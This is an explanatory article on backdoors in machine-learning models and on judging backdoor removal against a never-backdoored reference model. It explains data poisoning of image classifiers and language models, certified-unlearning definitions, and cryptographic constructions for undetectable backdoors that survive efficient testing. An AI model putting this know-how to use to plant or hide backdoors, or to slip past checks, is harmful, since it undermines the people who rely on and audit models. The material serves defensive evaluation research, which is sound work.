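# Indistinguishability from a never-backdoored model as the standard for backdoor removal

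## Backdoors, their removal and the clean model as yardstick

A backdoor is a behaviour built into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Attackers usually install a backdoor by planting or altering a small share of the training examples (the poisoned data), though someone with more access can tamper with the training code or edit the model's weights directly. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from major AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences start from an already trained model.

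Methods that try to remove a backdoor from such a model need a test of whether the removal has worked. Most papers check whether the trigger still has its effect. Under a stricter standard, the backdoor is gone only when no one can tell the treated model, meaning the backdoored model after removal, from a model built in the same way but without the poisoned data.

### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

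*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the best-known image example, in which the researchers acted as a dishonest contractor training a traffic-sign detector for a client. The training set held 8,612 images of American signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The researchers copied some stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit", and trained the detector on the originals and copies together. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

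Training proceeds as usual, adjusting the weights to reduce errors on the examples, and on the poisoned examples the yellow square predicts the label perfectly. The detector must also still classify the ordinary stop signs in the data correctly. A rule that applies only when the square is present matches the labels on both kinds of example. In one of their sign detectors, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. The client's validation images contain no yellow squares, so the usual acceptance test does not reveal the backdoor.

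Language models learn backdoors from text in much the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger string and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by sampling continuations of unseen text with and without the trigger and comparing their perplexity, which is high when text is improbable and incoherent. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the poisoned models, where an increase of 50 was enough to visibly degrade the text.

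It took 250 documents at every model size. For the largest model that is 0.00016% of the training tokens, so nobody would notice the poison by reading samples of the data. (With 100 documents the attack failed.)

### What removal methods do

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 20 attacks and 32 defences, divides methods for repairing trained models into those that change the network's structure and those that retune its weights. The main techniques are easier to follow when grouped by what the defender does.

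Fine-tuning is the simplest removal method. The defender continues training the model on a small set of trusted, clean examples in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. A variant, neural attention distillation, first fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as a teacher, then trains the backdoored model to match the teacher's intermediate-layer activations.

Pruning assumes that some neurons are mainly involved in responding to the trigger. *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024) describes adversarial neuron pruning, in which the defender perturbs the neurons, finds those whose perturbation pushes the output towards the backdoor behaviour, and sets their weights to zero.

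A defender who does not know the trigger can try to reconstruct it by searching for an input pattern that drives the model towards one particular answer. The defender can then use this approximation to train the model to stop responding to the trigger. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), for instance, has a separate phase for each step.

A defender who has found some of the poisoned examples can use unlearning methods. Some run training in reverse on those examples to raise the model's error on the attacker's labels, then repair the damage with clean data. Another, selective synaptic dampening, scales down the weights that matter more for the poisoned examples than for the rest of the training set. Aramandla also includes deleting the identified examples and retraining as a baseline.

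In this literature, "unlearning" can therefore mean either a family of techniques or the goal of undoing what particular data did to a model. A technique from the family may not achieve that goal, and plain fine-tuning, which is outside the family, could in principle achieve it.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Papers on backdoor removal nearly always report two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output:

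ASR = (triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output) / (all triggered inputs tested)

To measure ASR for an image classifier, the tester adds the trigger to test images and counts how many the model assigns to the attacker's target class, leaving out images that already belong there. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Both measures apply to text with small changes. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They defined ASR as the share of triggered generations that switched language, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered generations that did not.

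By these measures, a good removal method reduces ASR towards zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. However, quite different models can score the same on both.

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a defense may mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the weights that carried it are still largely in place but the tested trigger no longer activates them. ASR cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only how one trigger affects one fixed set of weights. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that backdoors persisted across the defended models it examined, even though their activation rates were low.

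An ASR of zero can also result from damage to the model. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started with a backdoored classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its ASR was 94.53% and its clean accuracy 70.5%. Editing the weights lowered ASR to 0.0% and clean accuracy only to 65.49%, but accuracy on clean images of the target class also fell to 0.0%. The model had stopped giving the attacker's answer because it no longer recognised that class at all. A short repair step raised target-class accuracy to 42.07% and ASR to 9.79%. Ranking the two versions by ASR alone would favour the one that could not recognise one of the ten classes.

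### The model trained without the poison

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero is also a doubtful target because models with no backdoor make mistakes, and some of those mistakes coincide with what the attacker wanted. Triggers can also confuse a clean model by covering part of the picture. Gu and colleagues found that their clean detector's accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the yellow square. The natural comparison for an ASR is therefore the base rate, which is how often a clean model gives the attacker's output.

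The clean reference model provides that rate and anything else one might want to compare. It stands in for the model that the same training would have produced if nobody had poisoned the data.

Machine unlearning, which grew up mainly around privacy, has long used a yardstick of this kind. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the field's name to Cao and Yang (2015). European data-protection law gives people a right to have an organisation erase their data, but a model already trained on that data keeps what it learned. The sure way to remove the data's influence is to delete the records and retrain from scratch. Mercuri and colleagues point out that this can take weeks and cost millions of dollars for a modern deep-learning model. Researchers therefore look for cheaper procedures and judge them by how closely the resulting model matches the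 retrained one.

Exact unlearning reproduces the result of retraining, typically by organising the original training so that a deletion requires redoing only part of the work. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. An exact method must therefore match the distribution of models that retraining could produce, rather than any particular model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model and accepts some difference from retraining. A formal bound, (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, can limit that difference.

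The same standard applies to backdoors if the poisoned data are treated as the records to delete. Hsieh and colleagues state their aim in almost these terms, as a model that performs, on both clean and poisoned inputs, like one retrained on only the clean part of the training data. Defenders in practice can seldom train that reference model, and those who could would have little need for a removal method. Researchers testing a method can train it more easily because they planted the poison themselves and know exactly which data to leave out.

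Researchers were making this comparison from early on. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which Abad and colleagues count as one of the first two countermeasures, proposed a way to find poisoned examples in a training set. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the defender then collects the network's internal representations of the training images, finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores each image by its distance from the class average along that direction. Poisoned images tend to stand out because the network has learned to amplify the trigger. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, somewhat more than the suspected number of poisoned ones, and trains a new network on the rest.

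Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and set the results beside a network trained on clean data, which reached 92.67% accuracy. In their main experiments the retrained networks scored between 92.24% and 93.01%. They also ran the clean network on each set of triggered images, and so published a base rate next to each result. Four of their runs show the pattern (the poison share is relative to the 5,000 training images of a class):

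| Target class | Poison share | ASR before removal | Poisoned images missed | ASR after removal and retraining | Base rate of the clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 5% | 74.20% | 57 | 2.00% | 1.20% |
| Cat | 5% | 98.60% | 0 | 8.30% | 8.00% |
| Deer | 10% | 99.90% | 0 | 1.60% | 1.00% |
| Frog | 5% | 88.80% | 10 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The cat row shows why ASR should be compared with a clean model's results. The ASR is 8.30%, and the clean network put 8.00% of the same images in the same class, a difference of three images out of the 1,000 tested per attack. Without that comparison, 8.30% could be mistaken for a backdoor that still works one time in twelve.

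This was an easy test, though, because the method ends by training a new network. In the runs where it caught every poisoned image, that network was itself trained on clean data, only slightly less of it, so close agreement should be expected. Matching a clean model is much harder for a method that edits the backdoored weights in place. The comparison also has only one clean-trained score per attack, so it doesn't show how much clean networks differ from one another, which matters when the gaps are this small. In the paper's supplementary runs, one retrained network scored 2.60% against a base rate of 1.10%, and the comparison can't establish whether the difference is a trace of the backdoor or ordinary variation.

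### Same in what, under what test, and as which model?

"Indistinguishable from a clean model" is an incomplete standard unless it specifies which behaviours must match. Average accuracy can hide differences between classes. Gu and colleagues' yellow-square detector was only 0.7 points less accurate than the clean one on average, but it was 5.4 points less accurate on speed-limit signs and 2.3 points more accurate on warning signs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues for reporting attack suppression, overall clean accuracy and changes in individual classes separately. However, it compares the repaired model with the backdoored one, and the poisoning may already have changed the backdoored model's accuracy on individual classes. Using a clean model as the reference avoids this problem.

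Whether a model seems indistinguishable from a clean one also depends on how thoroughly the tester looks for differences. Backdoors can respond to very specific triggers. When Souly and colleagues gave their language-switching models strings similar to the trigger, the models continued in English. A tester who guesses the trigger slightly wrong would therefore see a model that behaves just like a clean one. Even two models that behave the same on every ordinary input and on the known trigger can differ when someone searches for inputs that revive the backdoor, or trains both a little further to see whether it returns.

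*SCR* (2026), which like Spectral Signatures filters the training set and retrains, compares its filtered models with two clean reference models. One is trained on the poisoned dataset with every poisoned example removed. The other is trained on the original dataset from before the attack, which still contains those images, unaltered and correctly labelled. The first is the appropriate reference under unlearning theory, while the second represents what would have happened without the attack. The choice made little difference for overall accuracy in that study, since the filtered models came within 0.4 percentage points of both references on every dataset.

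A larger difference comes from the removal method's effect on any model, poisoned or not. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied the same eight defences to a backdoored model and to a practically clean twin, whose training data had at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. Seven of the defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth wrecked the twin. A treated model can thus fall short of an untouched clean model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Isolating what the poison left behind requires a treated clean control, which is a clean reference model that has gone through the same removal method.

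## The formal definition of indistinguishability from retraining

Training is random, so a second retrained model might differ from the first as much as the treated model does. Comparing the treated model's weights with those of a single retrained model is therefore uninformative. It is more useful to ask whether clean training would plausibly produce a model like the treated one. This is a question about probabilities, so the formal standard compares distributions of models.

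The usual notation comes from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019). A is the training algorithm, and A(D) is a random draw from the distribution of models that repeated runs on a dataset D would produce. A removal method M takes the trained model, the dataset and the data to forget, and returns a new model. The output of M is also random, if only because the trained model it takes as input is.

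### Exact unlearning and its relaxation

Write F for the data to forget and D∖F for what remains. Exact unlearning, as *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) states it, requires

distribution of M(A(D), D, F) = distribution of A(D∖F)

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which the model is the average of n numbers. To forget m of them, the unlearning algorithm subtracts their sum divided by n from the average, then multiplies the result by n/(n − m). The average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. Forgetting the 9 gives (5 − 9/3) × 3/2 = 3, which is the average of 2 and 4. Neither unlearning nor retraining is random here, so the output distribution of each is a single point, and the two points are the same.

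Neural networks offer no such shortcut, and Guo and colleagues therefore define a looser standard, (ε, δ)-certified removal. It requires that for every set T of models,

Pr[M(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] + δ

Each set T represents a property a model can have. For example, T could contain all models that label a certain photograph "speed limit", or all models with an unusually large weight in the second layer. The first inequality limits how much more often treated models can have the property than retrained ones, and the second limits how much less often. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

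The definition takes its form from differential privacy. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one training example barely changes the distribution of trained models. A model trained this way needs no removal step, since M can return it unchanged.

ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, while δ lets that strict bound fail for some low-probability events, as *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) explains. These events can include serious failures. For example, a method that retrains properly 95% of the time and returns the backdoored model unchanged the other 5% satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. For the guarantee to be useful, δ has to be well below any failure rate a defender could accept. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001 in their experiments.

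### The definition with poison as the data to forget

For a backdoor, the training set D consists of clean data C and poisoned data P, and P is what the method should forget. The treated model is M(A(C ∪ P), C ∪ P, P) and the clean reference model is A(C). The standard then reads, for every set T of models,

Pr[treated model ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[clean reference model ∈ T] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. (A method that doesn't use the list of poisoned examples simply ignores that input, and in practice few defenders have the full list.)

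Guo and colleagues write their basic definition for deleting a single example, the typical privacy request, but a backdoor depends on many examples at once. Sekhari and colleagues define removal for a whole set, which suits poison better. Under differential privacy, however, a guarantee of ε for one example weakens to kε for a group of k. If a training algorithm has ε = 0.5 per document, its guarantee against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used is ε = 125. Those documents could then change an outcome's probability by a factor of up to e^125, roughly 2 followed by 54 zeros, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

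Sekhari and colleagues also change the reference to a retrained model that has itself gone through M, with nothing to delete. In backdoor removal, this is the treated clean control. They make the change because, under Guo's version, the original training must include noise even if nobody ever asks for a deletion, and the noise lowers accuracy. With the new reference, the method's ordinary side effects appear in both models and cancel out in the comparison.

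This version has a loophole. A removal method that replaces every model with one that always answers "stop" passes with ε = δ = 0, because both sides of the comparison end up as the same useless model. Sekhari and colleagues close the loophole with a separate performance requirement. Their deletion capacity is the largest number of examples a method can remove before its expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by more than 0.01. Judging backdoor removal against a treated clean control requires a similar condition, because otherwise a defence that ruins both clean and backdoored models would pass.

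### What ε lets a tester detect

The inequalities are easier to read as limits on a test. A tester receives one model, which is either treated or retrained, and has to say which. However elaborate the procedure, it ends by flagging some models as treated and letting the rest pass, so it amounts to choosing a set T. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the tester flags a retrained model. The first inequality directly limits the chance of flagging a treated one:

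detection rate ≤ e^ε · α + δ

A second limit comes from the models that the tester lets pass. A retrained model passes with probability 1 − α, and the second inequality gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε · (1 − detection rate) + δ. Rearranging,

detection rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α − δ)

Both limits hold, so the smaller one counts. With δ = 0 they give these ceilings:

| ε | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms |
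|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20.1% |

Flagging 5% of models at random catches 5% of the formerly backdoored ones. At ε = 0.5, the best possible test with the same false-positive rate does only slightly better, even with unlimited computing power. At ε = 3, the ceiling is about 95%. A certificate with such a large ε guarantees very little, because it doesn't rule out a test that nearly always succeeds, though it doesn't show that such a test exists.

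The factor e^ε bounds a ratio of probabilities. Mercuri and colleagues describe it as a bound on the probability of telling the two models apart, but that can't be literally right, because e^ε is never below 1. Converting the ratio into a detection rate requires a false-alarm rate, as above.

The table also applies only to a tester who has one model. If the tester gets ten models, all treated or all retrained by independent runs, an ε of 0.5 for each adds up to 5, and the ceiling at 5% false alarms rises to 99.4%. Differences too small to detect in one model become detectable in a group, which is why estimating ε from trained models requires many models.

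### Weights, activations, outputs and further training

So far T has been a set of whole models, weights included. Researchers usually compare something narrower, and their choices fall into a rough order:

| Level | What the tester compares | What fixes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every parameter of the model | Training |
| Internal activations | Values inside the network on chosen inputs | The weights and the inputs |
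| Outputs | Answers on chosen inputs | The last layer's activations |
| Outputs after fine-tuning | Answers after a further training run | The weights, the new data and the run's random choices |

Weights come first because they determine the activations, the outputs and the response to fine-tuning. Activations at every layer determine the outputs. Testers usually get to the fine-tuning level last, but it doesn't rank below outputs, because two models can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to more training.

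*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves an extreme case. Three copies of a network receive the same input, and a final unit outputs their majority vote. The combined network gives the same answers as the original on all inputs. Changing any single weight can flip at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero for every weight. Gradient descent therefore leaves the network unchanged, whatever loss the defender picks, and comparing its outputs with the original's could not reveal this.

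### Why closeness in weights carries over to every probe

If treated and clean reference models satisfy the (ε, δ) bound at the level of weights, they satisfy it with the same ε and δ under any probe that takes a model as its input. The proof is short. Let f be the probe, say a measurement of attack success rate (ASR), and let S be any set of results. Collect into T all the models on which f gives a result in S. Then f(model) lies in S exactly when the model lies in T, so

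Pr[f(treated) ∈ S] = Pr[treated ∈ T]

≤ e^ε · Pr[clean reference ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[f(clean reference) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the roles reversed. Some probes make random choices of their own, such as the order of examples in a fine-tuning run. The argument then works for each fixed outcome of those choices, and averaging over them preserves the inequality. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, use the result in this general form, for any function of the model, deterministic or random.

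Under this definition, the probability that a treated model gives the attacker's answer on each triggered image is at most e^ε times the probability for a clean reference model, plus δ. Averaging over images gives the same relation between expected ASR and expected base rate. The clean network of Tran and colleagues classified 8.00% of triggered images as cats. If that were the average over many retrainings, a certificate with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 would cap the expected ASR of treated models at 13.2%. The same certificate would also apply to the results of a search for unknown triggers, or to the number of training steps needed to bring the backdoor back.

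The guarantee holds only when the probe looks at the final model alone. It does not cover an attacker who kept a copy of the backdoored model and compares it with the treated one. After light pruning, for instance, the attacker could recognise that most of the weights are the same. In privacy, He and colleagues note the parallel problem that someone who sees the model both before and after retraining may be able to infer the deleted data.

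Hsu and colleagues argue that slightly perturbed inputs can expose differences even between models that satisfy the certificate. Such differences can occur, but they are between two individual models, while the certificate compares distributions of models. They also state that with ε = δ = 0 the two models must agree on every input, but models drawn from the same distribution need not be identical. Two fair coins have the same distribution and still land differently half the time. Similarly, two retrained models can disagree about a hard image even though neither was ever trained on poisoned data. It would count against a treated model if it disagreed with retrained models more often than they disagree with each other.

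### Why small distances and passed tests prove less

"Close in weights" has so far meant that the distributions over weights are close. A small numerical distance between two sets of weights isn't enough, as Guo and colleagues show with a linear regressor in which each training example affects exactly one weight. The weights start at zero, so a weight ends up non-zero only if its example was in the data. A removal method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 leaves the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there. A backdoor could leave a similar faint trace in the weights for its trigger's pixels. A large distance doesn't imply different behavior either, since reordering a network's hidden neurons along with their connections can change its weights a lot without changing any of its outputs.

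The converse does not hold either. Mercuri and colleagues restate certified removal in terms of the model's output at each input taken separately, which is already weaker than the original definition. Consider an ambiguous road sign, photographed with and without the attacker's yellow square. Suppose half of all retrained models classify both photographs as "stop" and the other half classify both as "speed limit". Suppose half of all treated models classify the sign as "stop" without the square and "speed limit" with it, and the other half do the reverse. For each photograph alone, half the models of each kind answer "stop", so the two kinds are indistinguishable under the input-by-input definition, even though adding the square changes the answer of every treated model and of no retrained one.

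Testing inputs jointly fixes this example, but no finite list of test inputs fixes the general problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction that works on any network. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. The attacker then adds a small circuit alongside the network that checks whether the signs of the coordinates in each group have the parity given by that group's bit. If all n checks pass, the circuit replaces the network's output with the value the attacker has encoded in one reserved coordinate. Otherwise the network's output is unchanged.

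Any fixed input passes all the checks with probability 2^(−n) over the choice of secret. With n = 128 and a billion test inputs chosen in advance, the chance that any of them triggers the backdoor is below 2^(−98). The attacker can trigger it from any input by flipping at most n + 1 signs. The altered network's outputs match a clean network's on every test that anyone is likely to run, but the weights completely distinguish the two, because the added circuit appears in all altered networks and in essentially no clean ones.

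A single probe that separates treated from clean models better than the bound allows refutes the claim of indistinguishability at that ε and δ, but passing a probe confirms only what that probe measures. Passing every conceivable probe would establish the full claim, but only because those probes include reading the weights directly.

### Which models have certificates

A proof would remove the need for all this testing, but nearly all existing proofs concern models whose training problem has a single best solution. Guo and colleagues treat linear classifiers with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and a penalty on large weights. Before training, they add a random linear term to the loss. When a deletion request arrives, they take one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to jump close to the new minimum. The direction of the small slope that remains could reveal the deleted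 example, so they bound the slope's size and check that the random term is large enough to hide it. They retrain once repeated deletions push the total bound past what the random term can hide.

For least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step lands on the new minimum and ε = 0 with no noise. For other convex losses, when m examples leave together, the remaining slope is at most

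4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m))

where C limits how hard one example can pull on the weights, γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the size of the training set. The m² is bad news for backdoors. Ten times as much poison makes this worst-case bound about a hundred times looser. Guo and colleagues also found that unusual examples, such as oddly shaped handwritten digits, took the largest updates to remove. Poisoned examples are there to teach the model something the rest of the data doesn't, so they probably belong at the expensive end.

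In their scene-classification experiment, they trained a linear classifier on features from a network that had learned from public images. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The certificate in such a set-up covers only the linear layer, so it would not guarantee the removal of a backdoor that came from poison in the feature network's training data. The random term also has to be added to the loss during the original training, before anyone suspects poison, so it is too late for a defender who receives a finished model from elsewhere to add it.

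Later work covered a wider class of models but still required convexity. Sekhari and colleagues handle general convex losses and store only summary statistics of the training data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their method can delete n/d^(1/4) examples from a model with d parameters before performance suffers, compared with n/√d using differential privacy alone. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, that is 100,000 deletions compared with 10,000. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) also covers penalties with sharp corners, which are common in practice, but requires a stricter assumption about curvature. The Newton-step certificates of He et al. (2025) still assume a convex loss.

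*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes the standard differently, requiring the bound to hold on most datasets instead of all. This seems reasonable when the data are drawn at random, but it suits backdoors less well, because an attacker chose part of the dataset and may have done so to make the dataset one of the exceptions.

Deep networks don't satisfy the assumption behind these proofs. Their loss has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the whole path from there. Removing some examples might shift the minimum slightly or might lead training to a different minimum, and we can't tell which by taking a single step from the old solution. Guo and colleagues listed non-convex losses as unsupported. Hsu and colleagues similarly note that two families of certificates assume either a unique minimum or a unique long-run distribution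 for the training process.

A few methods can provide a certificate for deep networks. SISA, as He and colleagues describe it, splits the training set into parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions. To forget an example exactly, the defender retrains only the network that saw it. This suits a single deletion request, but if 250 poisoned examples are scattered at random over 20 parts, every part almost certainly contains some, and the defender has to retrain everything. Differentially private training also works in principle, but its guarantee weakens as the amount of poison grows, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. In Guo's experiments on photographs of house numbers, at a total ε of about 0.1, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy, while a linear layer with certified removal, trained on private features, reached 71.2%.

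More direct certificates have also begun to appear. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) cites one by Mu and Klabjan for nonconvex functions, and *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) cites one for deep neural networks. The usual ways of cleaning a backdoored network, such as fine-tuning, pruning and distillation, are heuristics with no such proof, so their users have to rely on probes.

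### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Goldwasser and colleagues use a definition from cryptography. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power. The (ε, δ) bound applies to all testers, including ones with unlimited computing power, whereas undetectability covers only efficient ones. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable even if a tester with unlimited computing power could tell the models apart.

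Their first theorem covers every training procedure, for a tester who can query the model but not read its weights. The construction replaces the parity checks described above with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key verifies them. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the attacker wrote into the message. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography already relies on this assumption.

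Even a tester who reads the weights can't find a triggering input without the secret key. They might well notice the verification circuit, though, because the construction doesn't disguise it.

The second theorem removes that weakness for one narrow type of model, a network with a single hidden layer of random cosine features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the vectors gᵢ and x. Honest training draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then fits only the outer weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but draws the gᵢ from a doctored distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ always lies very close to a whole number plus one half, for a secret vector k. Adding k to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by roughly an odd multiple of π:

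cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + k⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Every feature changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the classification flips. The vector k can be sparse, so the trigger alters only a small share of the coordinates.

A tester with all the weights and all the training data can't efficiently tell the doctored gᵢ from honest ones. This assumes that at least one of two standard problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard even for quantum computers, the same kind of assumption that post-quantum cryptography relies on. For the trigger to work reliably, the trained network must also leave every input at a non-negligible distance from its decision boundary. Otherwise, small errors in the approximation could cancel the flip. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common kind in practice, under a different hardness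 assumption.

Suppose the standard for backdoor removal required only that no efficient tester without the key could distinguish the treated model from a clean one. A removal method that did nothing would meet this standard on these models, because they already met it before treatment, with working backdoors. A true (ε, δ) certificate with small values would exclude such a backdoor, since a tester with unlimited computing power could find the key k by searching, but the probes that people can actually run are all efficient testers.

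The theorems only describe what happens as problems grow large and give no figures for a particular network. The cosine construction assumes that the hidden layer is not trained after it is drawn, whereas deep networks train their hidden layers. It is not known whether this construction's backdoor can survive gradient descent. The signature backdoor usually does, because its circuit stays inactive on every input the defender can produce and so receives no gradient. The attacker also has to control the training run or edit the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by data poisoning alone would probably be detectable, citing the spectral method of Tran and colleagues.

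An attack that tampers with the random numbers used in training leaves no poisoned data to delete, either, so the clean reference model would have to be trained on the same data with honestly drawn random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could instead demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm with randomness the client supplied. Producing this proof takes the trainer considerably more work than ordinary training, and the scheme is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

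## When a retrained model is the wrong target

The formal definition takes the list of data to forget as given. That is reasonable for a privacy request, since the person asking can say which records are theirs. But a defender with a backdoored model has to find the poisoned examples first and will usually miss some. "Retrained without the poison" could then mean without the poison the defender found or without all of it.

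Suppose F is the poison the defender found and P is everything the attacker planted. The clean reference model is A(D∖P). A removal method that exactly forgets F produces models distributed as A(D∖F), whose training data still include the leftover poison. The method qualifies for a perfect certificate, with ε = δ = 0, even if every model it produces still responds to the trigger.

### Retraining without the poison that was found

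In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much leftover poison matters. They turned about three pixels white near the bottom-right corner of 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as class zero. They trained a network on the altered dataset, gave each removal method a random share of the 500 images, from 10% to 100%, and tested the repaired network on new images with the white pixels added. Their main measure, corrected accuracy, is the share of these triggered images that the network classifies correctly. It is stricter than attack success rate (ASR), since replacing the attacker's answer with a different wrong answer lowers ASR but does not raise corrected accuracy.

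Retraining from scratch without the listed images brought no improvement until the list covered about 80% of the poisoned images, leaving 100 in the training set, or 0.2% of it. With the complete list, retraining gave the highest corrected accuracy of any method. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the images, and also on CIFAR-100 and a set of lymph-node scans.

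Goel and colleagues consider a defender who finds poison by checking a random sample of the data. Inspecting 1% of the dataset turns up about 1% of the poison, so this defender would have to check 40,000 images without a mistake to reach the 80% at which retraining begins to help. The threshold probably depends on the attack. In the bird run of Tran and colleagues, the filter caught only 77% of the poisoned images, but retraining still removed nearly all of the effect. That backdoor was weaker to begin with, and fewer poisoned images stayed in the data.

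Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain the effect by how much the bad examples resemble one another. Poisoned images all have the same trigger and label, so a network can learn the association from the few that remain and apply it to any image with the trigger. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so each one left in the data mainly spoils the network's answer for that one image. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cats and dogs, the result was in between, with retraining improving steadily as the list grew.

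The same should hold for text poisoning. If an attacker planted 1,000 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used and a defender found 70% of them, 300 would remain, and 250 were enough to backdoor a model at every size they tested.

Goel and colleagues also tested four methods that take less compute. Fine-tuning continues training on the images not on the list. Scrub alternates between pushing the network away from its original outputs on the listed images and keeping it close to them on the rest. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the listed images. All three treat the unlisted images as clean, so they reinforce any poison still among them. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) only scales down weights and doesn't train on the unlisted images.

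| Method | Removes the backdoor with 10% of the poison listed | Change in clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (points) | Change in clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 (points) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No | +0.75 | +0.23 | 49.93 |
| Fine-tuning | No | +0.97 | +0.40 | 10.52 |
| Scrub | No | +0.69 | +0.09 | 16.86 |
| Bad Teacher | No | +0.29 | +0.02 | 33.19 |
| SSD | Yes | −8.94 | −3.25 | 1.80 |

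SSD needed only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. It seems to work because the backdoor depends on a few exceptional weights, some around 800 times as important for the poisoned images as for the rest. For the cat and dog labels, every weight was less than 200 times as important, and SSD did nothing to remove the backdoor. SSD is also sensitive to its settings, and only a few of the runs that kept accuracy highest removed the backdoor.

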